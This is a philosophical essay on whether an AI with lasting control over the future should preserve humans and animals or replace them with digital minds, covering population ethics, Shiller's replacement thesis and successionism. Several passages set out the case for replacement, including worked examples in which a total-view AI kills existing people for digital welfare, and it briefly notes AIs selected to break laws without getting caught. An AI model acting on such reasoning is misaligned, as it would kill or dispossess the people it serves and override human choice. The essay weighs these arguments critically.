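# Should an AI that governs the long-run future preserve humans and other sentient animals?

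## What does it mean for a governing AI to preserve humans and other animals?

A governing AI is an AI system, or a coordinated group of them, with lasting and decisive control over how resources are used, at first on Earth and later perhaps across much of the reachable universe. No such system exists. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss the possibility partly because it would involve deciding whether humans and other sentient animals (those that can feel pleasure or pain) should go on existing when the resources they need to live could be used for something else.

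In its simplest form, the choice has two options. The AI can leave Earth more or less as it is, with its cities, farms, forests and seas. Or it can turn the planet's matter into computers, power them with the sunlight that now falls on fields and oceans, and run digital minds on them. A digital mind runs on computer hardware and, by assumption, has interests that matter morally. The second option is replacement, which means ending or phasing out biological beings so that artificial minds can have the resources. The literature often describes the same choice on a much larger scale. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites estimates that "planet-sized" computers could support 10^45 digital people per century in the Milky Way alone. Earth could support only a tiny fraction of that number.

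The answer that an AI should preserve humans and other animals is vague on its own. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls the statement "I oppose human extinction" meaningless until the speaker explains what "human" covers and what is bad about extinction. An instruction to an AI must be at least as precise, because the AI may be able to satisfy it in ways the people who wrote it never imagined.

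### What there is to preserve

Preserving humans could mean preserving the individuals now alive, their descendants, the species *Homo sapiens*, the human bodily form, or human culture. Preserving other animals could mean preserving wild ecosystems as well as the animals in them. Today all of these exist together, so nobody has to choose among them, but a governing AI could keep some and drop the rest.

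Preservation is easiest to define for a species. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) defines a species as extinct when all its individuals have died. By this definition, an AI that kept two hundred people in one enclosure and a breeding pack of wolves in another would have prevented the extinction of both species, even if eight billion people had died and the wolves' forest was gone.

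Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, raises a similar worry with three cases. In one, a catastrophe leaves a man and a woman who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. In the third, every human leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. *Homo sapiens* survives in all three, but Finneron-Burns doubts that people who worry about extinction would take much comfort from that. So they must also care about what humans can do and how well their lives go.

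But if only reason, culture and flourishing matter, humanity can continue with no humans in it. Some philosophers define humanity in ways that allow this. Nick Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Toby Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Torres points out that, under Bostrom's definition, an AI could kill everyone and take their place without causing "human extinction", because the AI would itself be intelligent and from Earth. The definition may be harmless in philosophy, but it would be useless as an instruction to a governing AI, which could satisfy it merely by surviving.

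Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. The reason for including bodies draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams. From the point of view of the universe, it makes no difference which creatures think and make music, but it matters to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. This seems a fair account of why humans care. It is a weaker reason for an AI, which has no such kinship and would have to adopt humans' partiality on their behalf. The definition also has an awkward consequence in the third case above. Humanity has by definition already ended there, so an AI whose only duty was to preserve humanity would owe the wretched survivors nothing. It is safer to treat the possible objects of preservation separately and say each time which one is at stake.

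### Uploading, enhancement and childlessness

Uploading means transferring a mind from a brain to a computer that emulates the brain's processes. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda on how AI might cause human extinction, ask whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations of human minds kept running. They leave the question open because they suspect the answer makes little difference to most current approaches to safety, but they add that it could become important later. The question matters immediately for a governing AI, because the AI could deliberately replace all biological humans with emulations.

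If an AI uploaded everyone, the human species and the human body would be gone, but culture could continue. It is much harder to say whether the people who were uploaded would survive. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports a 2020 poll of professional philosophers in which 54% of about a thousand respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that uploading is death, and 27% towards the view that it is survival. Opinion is less settled than those figures suggest, because 44% in the same poll favoured a psychological account of personal identity and only 19% a biological one. On a psychological account, a person lasts as long as the right memories and character do, so a faithful upload looks like survival. Still, if the majority is right about uploading, the AI would have killed everyone, however closely the uploads resembled them.

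Gradual enhancement could end the human species without anyone dying early. Torres (2023), in the polemical article *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, imagines people who alter their genes over one or two generations, connect their brains to computers and stop ageing, after which the remaining unmodified humans die out. Torres calls this terminal extinction, because *Homo sapiens* has disappeared for good, but not final extinction, which also requires that the species have no successors. *Defining Extinction*, from Recently Extinct Species, describes a similar process in ordinary evolution called phyletic extinction, in which a species' descendants live on but have changed so much that they no longer count as members of it. The cut-off is largely arbitrary. An AI with a duty to the species would have to pick a cut-off and stop people from crossing it, whereas an AI with a duty only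 to individuals and their descendants would have no such reason to interfere.

If everyone freely decided not to have children, nobody would be killed, but the species would be gone in about 120 years, by Torres's reckoning. Torres separates the process of Going Extinct from the state of Being Extinct. People who think only the process can be bad would not object to this extinction. People who count the state as a further loss can agree with the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres, who belongs with qualifications to the first camp, also considers a version in which a superintelligence persuades everyone to make this choice, and thinks that this camp would presumably still not object, provided that the arguments are good and nobody is coerced. But an AI able to persuade every person on Earth could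 probably do it with bad arguments too, and it is hard to see who could check.

### Forms of responsibility

Even when we agree on what should be preserved, "responsible for preserving" can mean different things. An AI might treat preservation as a constraint and never destroy the humans or the animals, whatever else it does. It might pursue their flourishing as a goal. Or it might treat their existence as one value to weigh against others, including the well-being of the digital minds it could make instead.

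A constraint is the firmest of these and requires the least of the AI. An AI that obeyed one would not dismantle an inhabited Earth, but it could do nothing during a pandemic. Critch and Krueger mention a kind of extinction that humanity could prevent at every point along the way but never does. A constraint against destroying people would give an AI no reason to intervene in such a case. A goal of making the species flourish would give it one, but would also give it a reason to work against voluntary childlessness.

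If a governing AI weighs preservation against other values, whether it preserves humans and other animals depends on what those other values are. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes an extreme case involving super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human. Once they exist, a simple utilitarian calculation has humans hand over everything and perish, unless they are still useful. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise that leaves humans a small share. They also note that deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever their benefits, often forbid redistributing other people's possessions in this way.

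An AI could combine these forms of preservation. For example, it could rule out killing people but still weigh preserving a wild ecosystem against other uses of the land. So two people who both say that an AI "should preserve life on Earth" may disagree about nearly every decision it makes.

The discussion so far concerns what a governing AI should do, whereas Critch and Krueger's main argument concerns what it would do. They call an AI prepotent if its deployment would transform Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change. This comes close to a governing AI, though a prepotent system need not be steering towards anything in particular. Humans can live only within narrow ranges of temperature, air pressure, radiation and oxygen, and most possible states of the planet fall outside them. A prepotent AI that nobody had taken care to make safe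 would therefore probably make Earth unsurvivable for humans. If this is right, it is a reason to expect harm by default, but it has no bearing on whether it would be wrong for an AI that had the choice and understood it to replace us.

### Two ways of counting well-being

Much of the dispute over replacement stems from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist. According to *Total view* on EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the total view holds that one outcome is better than another "if and only if it contains greater total wellbeing". The extra wellbeing can come from better lives or from more lives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, morality is about making people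 happy, not about making happy people. "People" in this debate means any being whose interests count morally, according to EA Forum's *Person-affecting views*, so an existing cow or an existing digital mind qualifies.

A small example shows where the two views differ. Shulman and Bostrom suppose, for illustration, that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. In this example, the AI controls a power supply for the next 80 years. The supply supports 100 people, each with 40 years left to live, and every year of life, human or digital, counts as one unit of well-being. The AI can leave the supply to the people, whose 100 descendants take over after 40 years. It can switch the supply to digital minds at once, which kills the 100 people. Or, if the 100 choose to have no children, it can wait until they have died and then switch.

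| What the AI does | Units for the 100 people now alive | Units for everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the supply to people | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Switches at once | 0 | 960,000 | 960,000 |
| Waits 40 years, then switches | 4,000 | 480,000 | 484,000 |

On the total view, the AI should switch at once, and waiting for the sake of the 100 wastes 476,000 units. On a person-affecting view, switching at once is the worst of the three options, because the 100 lose everything and the digital minds, who will not exist unless the AI makes them, cannot count as missing out. But a person-affecting view gives no reason to prefer leaving the supply to people over waiting and then switching, because the human descendants, like the digital minds, are merely possible people. So this view gives the AI reason to protect living individuals, but reason to preserve the species only in so far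 as those individuals care about having successors, as many do.

Shulman and Bostrom think that most people would reject the strict version, because it also implies that nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A weaker version, which gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else, may have wider appeal. In the example, the AI should wait rather than switch at once only if a year for one of the 100 counts more than 120 times as much as a year for a digital mind. This threshold equals the energy ratio, so it would be higher if digital minds were more efficient.

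### Whether digital minds can be conscious

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Consciousness is the capacity for any experience at all, so whatever is sentient is also conscious. There is no agreement on which beings, or even which animals, are sentient or conscious. In the PhilPapers poll, 89% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some cats are conscious, 65% said the same of fish and 35% of flies. For future AI systems, 39% were in favour and 27% against.

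The case for replacement assumes that digital minds can be conscious, and Shulman and Bostrom openly state this assumption about suitably designed AI. If it is false, and if nothing can go well or badly for a thing with no experiences, then every digital unit in the table becomes zero, and holders of both views can agree that the AI must not switch while the 100 are alive. Torres calls the result of replacing humankind with such machines normative extinction, meaning that successors exist but lack something they ought to have. In that case, uploading would also end all experience for everyone who underwent it, and no one would experience a culture that only machines kept up.

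The second supposition is open to dispute. Shulman and Bostrom point out that one can attribute preferences to a machine without making any controversial claim about consciousness, so someone who thinks that well-being consists in satisfied preferences may still have to count the well-being of machines that feel nothing. Some accounts of moral status also do not require consciousness.

On the total view, mere doubt about digital consciousness also does little to protect the 100. In the example, an AI that maximised expected total well-being would rather switch at once than leave the supply with people if it put the probability of digital consciousness above 1 in 120.

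## What is the case for replacing humans and animals with artificial minds?

The total view implies replacement once digital minds are efficient enough and likely enough to be conscious, and some people will take that as a reason to reject the view. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), starts from the more widely shared belief that it is wrong to leave future generations far worse off for a small gain to ourselves. He argues from this that humans should plan their own extinction and leave the Earth's resources to artificial creatures with better lives.

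### Shiller's argument for a planned extinction

Shiller's argument has four premises:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, and to leave out the defects that make human lives worse.
2. If a modest sacrifice on our part would make the lives of future generations much better, we should make it, even if different beings will then exist.
3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial creatures could get better lives out of them than humans do.
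4. Humans could die out in relative comfort, so the cost to living people would be low.

He concludes that once we can design such creatures, we should engineer our own extinction so that they can have the resources. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

Shiller mostly takes the possibility of conscious machines for granted. He argues that evolution shaped human bodies for survival rather than well-being, leaving us with defects that an engineer starting from scratch would not need to copy. We age, we want things we cannot have, and we are often cruel to each other.

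Shiller defends the moral premise by starting from a weaker one. Suppose we ruin the climate for our own profit. Our choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who later live in the ruined climate would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are worth living, we have not made any of them worse off. Most people still think the choice is wrong. The reason must then be that we chose a future with less well-being over one with more, and the same objection applies to people who could bring about a much better future with little sacrifice but decline to. Shiller adds that most far-reaching policies do some harm in the far future, so a morality that counted only harms could rule out nearly all of them.

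Shiller also draws on the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents who can choose between possible children should pick the one likely to have the best life. Shiller thinks it makes no moral difference if that child is made of silicon.

The extinction Shiller has in mind is slow. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last. He rules out forcing this on people, and he does not claim that anyone should be barred from having biological children. Nobody would have to commit suicide, and the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial progeny. He leaves open whether we have a duty to replace ourselves and calls replacement only "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

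The argument depends on these limits. An AI that killed people, or sterilised them against their will, would impose a very heavy burden on them, and the moral premise covers only light burdens. In the power supply example, Shiller would presumably have the AI wait until the 100 people had died, although the total view favours switching at once. His argument is also addressed to humans. Even if it gives them a good reason to make way for artificial minds, that would not by itself entitle a governing AI to make the decision for them, just as a family's good reason to give away its house does not entitle a charity to seize it.

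One objection Shiller answers is that imperfection gives human lives depth. He replies that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could give artificial creatures whatever obstacles were good for them, including romantic disappointment. Another objection is that we could perfect humans instead. He thinks that building new minds would be easier than repairing existing ones, and that even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space.

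The third objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do. He also concedes that we could keep a "token number" of people in small communities for diversity's sake. If a few people can stay, the argument supports giving artificial minds most of the resources, which is much less drastic than the extinction his thesis calls for.

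In a footnote he considers a stronger thesis, that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, and finds it about as plausible. He calls the lives of wild animals "desperate and uncertain" and thinks the world would be better if artificial creatures with the best possible lives replaced them. It is hard to see how the limits he sets for humans could apply to animals, since animals cannot agree to stop breeding and somebody would have to stop them. The footnote also seems to conflict with his reply about diversity, where he says one advantage of an artificial population is that it could let part of the Earth return to its natural state.

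### The cost to living people

I expect most resistance to the claim that dying out would do living people little harm. Shiller grants that we are attached to our species but compares this to biases in favour of our own sex or race. That may be a good reason to discount the attachment when we judge which future is best, but the attachment still affects how much extinction would harm us, because people who have built their lives around children and grandchildren would lose something whether or not an impartial judge would approve.

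John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, suggests that such offspring could make the loss smaller. He borrows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that much of the meaning in our lives depends on others living after us. A cancer researcher, for example, would find her work much less worthwhile if she knew everyone would die soon after her. Danaher argues that these later lives need not be human. Artificial offspring that cared about the same things could carry on our projects, and they would be better at surviving because they would not need oxygen or water and could live long enough to travel between stars.

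Danaher argues for creating artificial minds because of what they would do for our lives, whereas Shiller argues for it because of how good their own lives would be. Danaher therefore wants offspring whose abilities are within the human range or slightly beyond it, since creatures too different from us might not care about our projects. He also says that he does not want to end biological reproduction and that the two kinds of offspring could coexist. So his argument gives an AI a reason to create artificial minds but no reason to remove humans.

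### How digital minds could do more with less

Shiller says little about how much better artificial creatures would use resources, but Shulman and Bostrom give nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. The idea of a super-beneficiary goes back to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require us to give it everything. Derek Parfit observed that a large enough population has the same effect and is easy to imagine, whereas it is hard to imagine one creature whose life is millions of times better than the best human life.

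Three of the nine advantages matter on almost any account of well-being:

- **Copying.** Software can multiply as fast as the hardware for it becomes available. A digital population could grow as much within part of a human lifetime as a human population would in several centuries.
- **Cost of living.** A digital mind needs electricity and hardware, but no house or farmland, and it does not suffer from disease or ageing.
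- **Speed.** Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

Other advantages depend on what well-being is. If well-being is pleasure, digital minds could spend more of their time in pleasant states, because they would not need the boredom and tolerance that make our pleasures fade. Their pleasures might also be more intense than any of ours, for an evolutionary reason that Shulman and Bostrom give. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, whereas no meal or mating affects its reproductive success as much per second. Natural selection may therefore have produced pains stronger than any pleasure, and an engineer could build minds without this asymmetry. They admit that this is more speculative.

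If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, designers could create minds whose preferences take almost no resources to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's example is a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers would deny that satisfying such a pointless preference adds to well-being, but digital minds could also satisfy more familiar preferences, such as those for love or achievement, in virtual reality with few resources. Making preferences superhumanly strong is more problematic. In the standard theory, the strength of a preference is defined only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so we would first need a way to compare a machine's preferences with a person's.

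According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for us whatever we feel about them. Digital minds could also have more of these than we do, and could be morally better than we are if they were motivated from the start to do what is right. The last of the nine advantages is size. It would be a coincidence if minds on the human scale were the most efficient at producing well-being. For example, much of our cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be no less aware than people who can see.

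Some of these advantages multiply when combined. In Shulman and Bostrom's energy comparison, the energy that supports one human year would support 120 digital years. If a 40-year-old would otherwise live to 80, the energy for her remaining 40 years would support 4,800 digital years, or 60 lives of 80 years. If each digital year were also three times as good as a human one, those 4,800 years would be worth 14,400 human years, 360 times as much as the 40 she would lose.

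The energy ratio is an illustration and the factor of three is my own assumption, so 360 is not a forecast. Running minds faster would not add much to that figure, because running a mind twice as fast initially takes nearly twice the hardware. But a digital mind that already exists could gain thousands of years of experience from running faster, and even someone with a person-affecting view would have to count that gain.

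### Equal status and the utilitarian conclusion

This favours replacement only if a digital mind's well-being counts as much as ours. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a principle of substrate non-discrimination from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under this principle, two minds that work the same way and have the same experiences have equal moral status, whatever they are made of. A companion principle gives equal status to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Together, the principles rule out giving a person's exact digital copy less weight because it runs on silicon or was made in a factory.

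The principles apply to minds that are alike, but most digital minds may be very unlike ours, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that we may owe different things to different kinds of mind. The principles also don't require anyone to maximise anything. The extreme conclusion, that humans should hand over everything and perish, comes from adding simple utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. On that view, if digital minds have equal status and use resources better, any energy that goes to a human is wasted unless the human is useful to them. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise, and in one example of it humans keep 0.01% of the resources.

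Digital minds also pose a problem for people who reject utilitarianism. Suppose a government pays a basic income to humans and digital minds alike. If everyone gets the same amount, a fast-growing digital population would push the payment below what a human needs to live. If the government instead spends the money where it does the most good, it will pay for a year of a digital mind's life rather than a day of a human's. Digital minds could also outvote us. To avoid these outcomes, we would have to favour humans over beings of equal status or limit how fast digital minds reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom think limits might be fair, because we would surely restrict human reproduction too if people could have children as quickly and easily as digital minds could.

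Another response is not to create super-beneficiaries at all. Shulman and Bostrom attribute to the philosopher Nicholas Agar the argument that we have a reason to oppose creating such beings because they would have claims on our resources. A governing AI would have to weigh their interests once they exist, but not before, at least if possible minds have no claim to be created.

If well-being is only pleasure, the utilitarian calculation might not favour digital people either. It would favour huge numbers of tiny minds if, as minds get larger, their pleasure grows more slowly than the resources they need, and a few giant minds if it grows faster. The logical end point is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources, which might have no memories, friends or thoughts. Shiller's artificial creatures could fall in love and write novels, and he agrees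 that something valuable would be lost if we used the whole Earth for identical creatures, however good their lives were. Supporters of replacement who are repelled by hedonium therefore accept that something besides efficiency matters. They then have to explain why what hedonium lacks matters in a digital mind but gives us no reason to keep humans.

### Descendants, speciesism and worthy successors

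Some people welcome replacement because they see AI as the next stage of evolution, not because of calculations of well-being. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized this view in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The title refers to intelligent machines, which he saw as our offspring.

*Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a more precise version. It says that in Darwinian theory, a thing's descendants are the future things it causes that resemble it and tend to produce further things like themselves. DNA is only one way to do this. The essay argues that AIs are literally our descendants because they inherit our culture, and that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants even when these are different from them. A reader's comment objects that people care about particular people and about humanity, but rarely about descendants as such. The essay's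 definition gives the objection some support, because it also makes a novel a descendant of its author, and no one thinks that authors should die to make room for their novels. The essay does say that the descendants most worth indulging include those that do the least harm to other descendants, which would count against an AI that killed our children.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, also compares AIs to children. He asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts an essay about people with such views, Sutton was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, and replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." This is a fair reply to someone who wants to preserve the species for its own sake, but it does not answer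 the objection that wiping out humanity means killing several billion people. The comparison with children does not answer it either, because parents expect their children to outlive them but do not usually accept being killed by them.

According to Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026), Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015 because Musk disagreed that we should let digital minds take over. The charge is fair against someone who gives a digital mind's interests less weight merely because it is not human, but not against someone who thinks that people who are already alive should not have to die, since that person could say the same about digital minds. An impartial AI would also have to count humans' interests, including their interest in staying alive.

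Musk may since have moved closer to Page's view. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes a post of 5 October 2026 in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. Many readers took the post as support for replacing humans, though Musk did not say in that sentence what should happen to humans afterwards.

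Daniel Faggella, who organises events on the subject, argues that an AI should be a "worthy successor" before it takes over. According to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an AI so powerful and wise that we would be glad for it, and not humanity, to "determine the future path of life itself". At a symposium in New York in September 2025, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that may not be the best one to carry it. Since he values consciousness rather than its carrier, an AI that felt nothing would presumably not be worthy.

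Faggella's definition is about who decides the future, and it does not require anyone to die. A worthy successor might decide to look after us. People can also expect a handover of control without wanting humans to disappear. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who expects permanent rule by a benevolent AI. He would prefer a different outcome, but he thinks this one is much better than everyone dying. Some people at the New York symposium went further than Faggella. Samuel reports that a researcher from a major AI company said he was fine with humans not surviving, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

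Others want humans to become something else. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want newly built AIs to displace us from people who want to become posthuman themselves, for instance by uploading their minds. Torres, who is hostile to both groups, points out that many in the second group reject successionism. They may also accept coexistence with people who choose to stay as they are. Torres doubts that such coexistence would last, but that prediction does not show that everyone who wants to become posthuman wants the rest of us gone.

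### Does evolution favour what is good?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks agrees with the successionists that evolution may favour AIs, but sees this as a danger. Natural selection works wherever things vary, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates, and he argues that AI systems will do all three. But the systems that spread most need not be good. Hendrycks imagines two companies' AIs, one with the rule "never break the law" and the other with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second AI has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, gives similar examples from biology, including lions that kill infants and chimpanzees that attack other communities.

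If evolution favours something, it may be likely to happen, but it could still be terrible. I think this is a decisive reply to anyone who argues that AIs should replace us because evolution is heading that way. David Shapiro used to think of humans as a stepping stone to machine life. He now disagrees, but in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), he still finds it compelling that nothing about humans guarantees we will always be superior to machines. That may well be true, but being inferior to machines would not be a reason for us to die for them.

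Hendrycks's argument also casts doubt on Shiller's first premise, that we will be able to make our successors caring and wise. If companies and armies are competing, the minds they build may turn out deceptive and ruthless whatever their designers intended. The worry is weaker for a governing AI that already has lasting and decisive control, because it would have no serious competitors and could take its time deciding what kind of minds to create. But that AI may itself have gained control by winning a competition that rewarded the wrong traits.

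Another common reply is that people believe in replacement because it is comforting. People who build advanced AI while believing it could end humanity can more easily justify their work if they see that end as a noble step in cosmic history. This may partly explain why the idea appeals to people in the industry, but it does not show that the idea is false. People who warn of AI disaster could likewise be accused of enjoying the belief that they know a terrible secret. Still, people in the industry have reason to check their arguments carefully when the conclusion is so convenient for them.

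### If the successors felt nothing

The most serious risk of replacement is that the new minds might have no experiences, in which case we would have given up humans and animals for nothing. Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know we had created artificial minds. He adds that this doubt does not affect the moral question, since we might later learn enough about consciousness to resolve it.

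An obvious response is to find out whether digital minds are conscious before replacing people. Whether this helps on the total view depends on how much time is at stake. The power supply in the earlier example gives 100 units of well-being a year if people use it and 12,000 if conscious digital minds do. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that digital minds are conscious, and could find out for certain by studying them for ten years. If they are not conscious, it will leave the supply to people permanently.

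| How long the supply lasts | Expected total if the AI switches at once | Expected total if it studies for ten years first |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 480,000 | 424,500 |
| 8,000 years | 48,000,000 | 48,340,500 |

With 80 years of power, the ten-year delay uses up too much of the time in which digital minds might flourish, so the AI should gamble rather than wait. The break-even point is about 1,190 years. With 8,000 years, the delay matters much less than the risk that the power goes for thousands of years to machines that feel nothing. An AI planning for the long-run future would therefore have good reason to study consciousness before replacing anyone, even if it cared only about total welfare.

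But the example assumes that ten years of study would settle the question. If Shiller's sceptic is right that no amount of study could settle it, then on the total view the AI would gain nothing by waiting, and it would have to act on whatever probability it started with.

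## Do humans and animals already alive have claims that possible minds lack?

The total view gives the same weight to the well-being of a living person and that of a mind an AI could create. Many people think this overlooks an important difference. A farmer who would starve if the AI took her land already exists and can object, while a mind that has not been created cannot. This difference could justify protecting the living on three grounds: they may have rights, death may harm them, or outcomes may matter only through their effects on particular individuals. These grounds often support the same conclusions, but none of them rules out every outcome that defenders of humanity fear.

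### Rights against being killed or dispossessed

A right limits what anyone may do to its holder, even for a good purpose. Philosophers call such limits deontological constraints. An AI that respected them would not kill one person to make room for ten happier minds, or seize a farm to build a data centre.

Even if humans and animals already alive have rights, those rights don't settle much of what the AI should do. Nobody owns Jupiter or the light of other stars, so the AI could use nearly everything beyond Earth without dispossessing anyone. A right not to be killed does not oblige the AI to cure or feed people. Animals have no legal title to the places they live in, so any right to stay there must rest on something else, such as their need for a habitat.

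The answer also depends on where moral claims come from. Contractarian theories derive them from the terms that parties would agree on, given their bargaining power. Shulman and Bostrom note that such theories might entitle humans to a large share if humans were much more powerful than digital minds. Under a governing AI, humans would have almost no power, so these theories might entitle them to almost nothing.

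Under contractualism, a different theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, an act is right only if we can justify it to each person it affects. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, argues that on this theory extinction could be wrong only because of the pain, death or psychological trauma it causes existing people. On this view, the millions who would never be born do not count, and neither does the loss of civilisation. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that the theory itself does not rule out possible people having a claim to exist. If they are right, possible digital minds might have such claims too, and anyone who favours the living would have to show that these claims are weaker.

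### The harm of death

On a common account, death harms the one who dies by taking away the good life they would otherwise have had. Even a painless death that comes without warning can do this.

Death may harm some individuals more than others. According to McMahan's *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (2025), a being's interest in a future good is stronger the better that good would be and the more closely the being is connected psychologically to its future self, for example through memories, desires and character. On this view, an adult with plans for the next thirty years has a strong interest in living on, while a newborn baby or an animal with no idea of its own future has a weak one.

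McMahan borrows a thought experiment from Bernard Williams in which, over the next hour, you lose all your memories, beliefs and desires but stay conscious, and then someone tortures your body. It seems rational to fear the torture, so continuity of consciousness alone gives a being an interest, even if a weak one, in what happens to it.

The harm of death gives an AI a reason to prevent deaths as well as a reason not to kill. Unlike a right, this harm could be weighed against other harms and benefits. It also gives the AI no reason to ensure that anyone new is born, since death cannot deprive someone who never lives.

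### Narveson and Frick on making happy people

Narveson's slogan about making people happy sums up an argument he had made some years earlier in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). He asks whose happiness increases when a happy child is born. The child's does not, because there was no earlier state in which the child was less happy, and nobody else's need change. He imagines a king who tells his subjects that their country will soon be happier because it is about to absorb a city of very happy Martians. The average will rise, but none of the subjects will gain anything. An AI that filled the deserts with happy digital minds and announced that Earth was now happier would make the same mistake.

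Narveson still thinks it is wrong to have a child who would be miserable. He argues that we break a duty to relieve suffering only if someone exists whose suffering we have failed to relieve. A miserable child would be such a person, but if we don't create a happy child, nobody exists who has missed out on happiness.

Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, defends the Procreation Asymmetry, the view that we have strong reason not to create a miserable life, but that a life's happiness is not by itself a reason to create it. Frick argues that well-being matters because people matter, and that people matter because of properties they have, such as the ability to choose their own ends. Someone who never exists has no properties. On his view, then, if a happy person is never created, we have nothing to regret for that person's sake.

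He compares creating people to making promises. We should not make a promise we cannot keep, but being able to keep one is no reason to make it. Similarly, lacking an oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Everest, but having one is not a reason to climb it.

On Frick's view, an AI could not justify killing or impoverishing anyone by pointing to the happiness of the minds it would create. It would also have a strong reason not to create minds that suffer. But it would be free to use spare resources to create happy minds, or to create none.

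Shulman and Bostrom point out that the asymmetry can also work against the living, since it may require existing humans to accept large losses if this is the only way to prevent the creation of extremely miserable digital minds. Some versions also require the future as a whole to contain at least as much happiness as misery. Under those versions, an AI that foresaw suffering it could not prevent would have a reason to create happy minds to offset it.

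*Against conditional beneficence*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons to bring about good states of affairs with reasons that concern individuals. It does seem possible to value people for their own sake and also think it good that there will be more of them, as many parents do. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) also criticize Frick's account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, although they find it more plausible than earlier ones.

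### Singer's replaceability argument

The philosopher Peter Singer argues that some animals are replaceable. By this he means that it can be permissible to kill one painlessly if you also create another whose life will contain at least as much good as the dead one would still have had. Persons, in the philosophical sense of self-conscious and to some degree rational beings, are not replaceable in this way. As McMahan presents it, Singer's argument has four steps:

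1. An animal with no idea of itself as having a future cannot want to go on living, so a painless death frustrates no such desire.
2. What is lost is the pleasure the animal would have had, and this pleasure is equally valuable whoever has it.
3. If we create another animal that is at least as happy, we make up for the loss.
4. Persons usually want to go on living. Frustrating that desire is worse than losing an equal amount of pleasure, and creating someone else does not make up for it.

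Singer later accepted that the first three steps also apply to human fetuses and newborn babies, which made him notorious. By the same reasoning, if it makes no difference who has the pleasure, a governing AI could replace a hen with a digital mind that enjoys itself as much and uses less energy.

### McMahan's critique

McMahan begins with an objection by the legal philosopher Herbert Hart. Hart asked why, if a new animal's pleasures can make up for those of a dead one, a new person's satisfied desires can't make up for a dead person's frustrated ones. Singer replied that an unsatisfied desire is like a debt, and that satisfying it only clears the debt. On this view, we gain nothing by creating desires in order to satisfy them, which is why we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water.

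McMahan objects that this reply would mean satisfied desires can never make a life worth living, since satisfying a desire would only bring us back to zero and frustrating one would leave us below it. The comparison with debt may suit thirst, which matters only if we are going to stay alive anyway, but it does not suit desires that give us a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to see a child grow up. Satisfying those is a positive good, and it should be just as good in the life of someone who does not exist yet.

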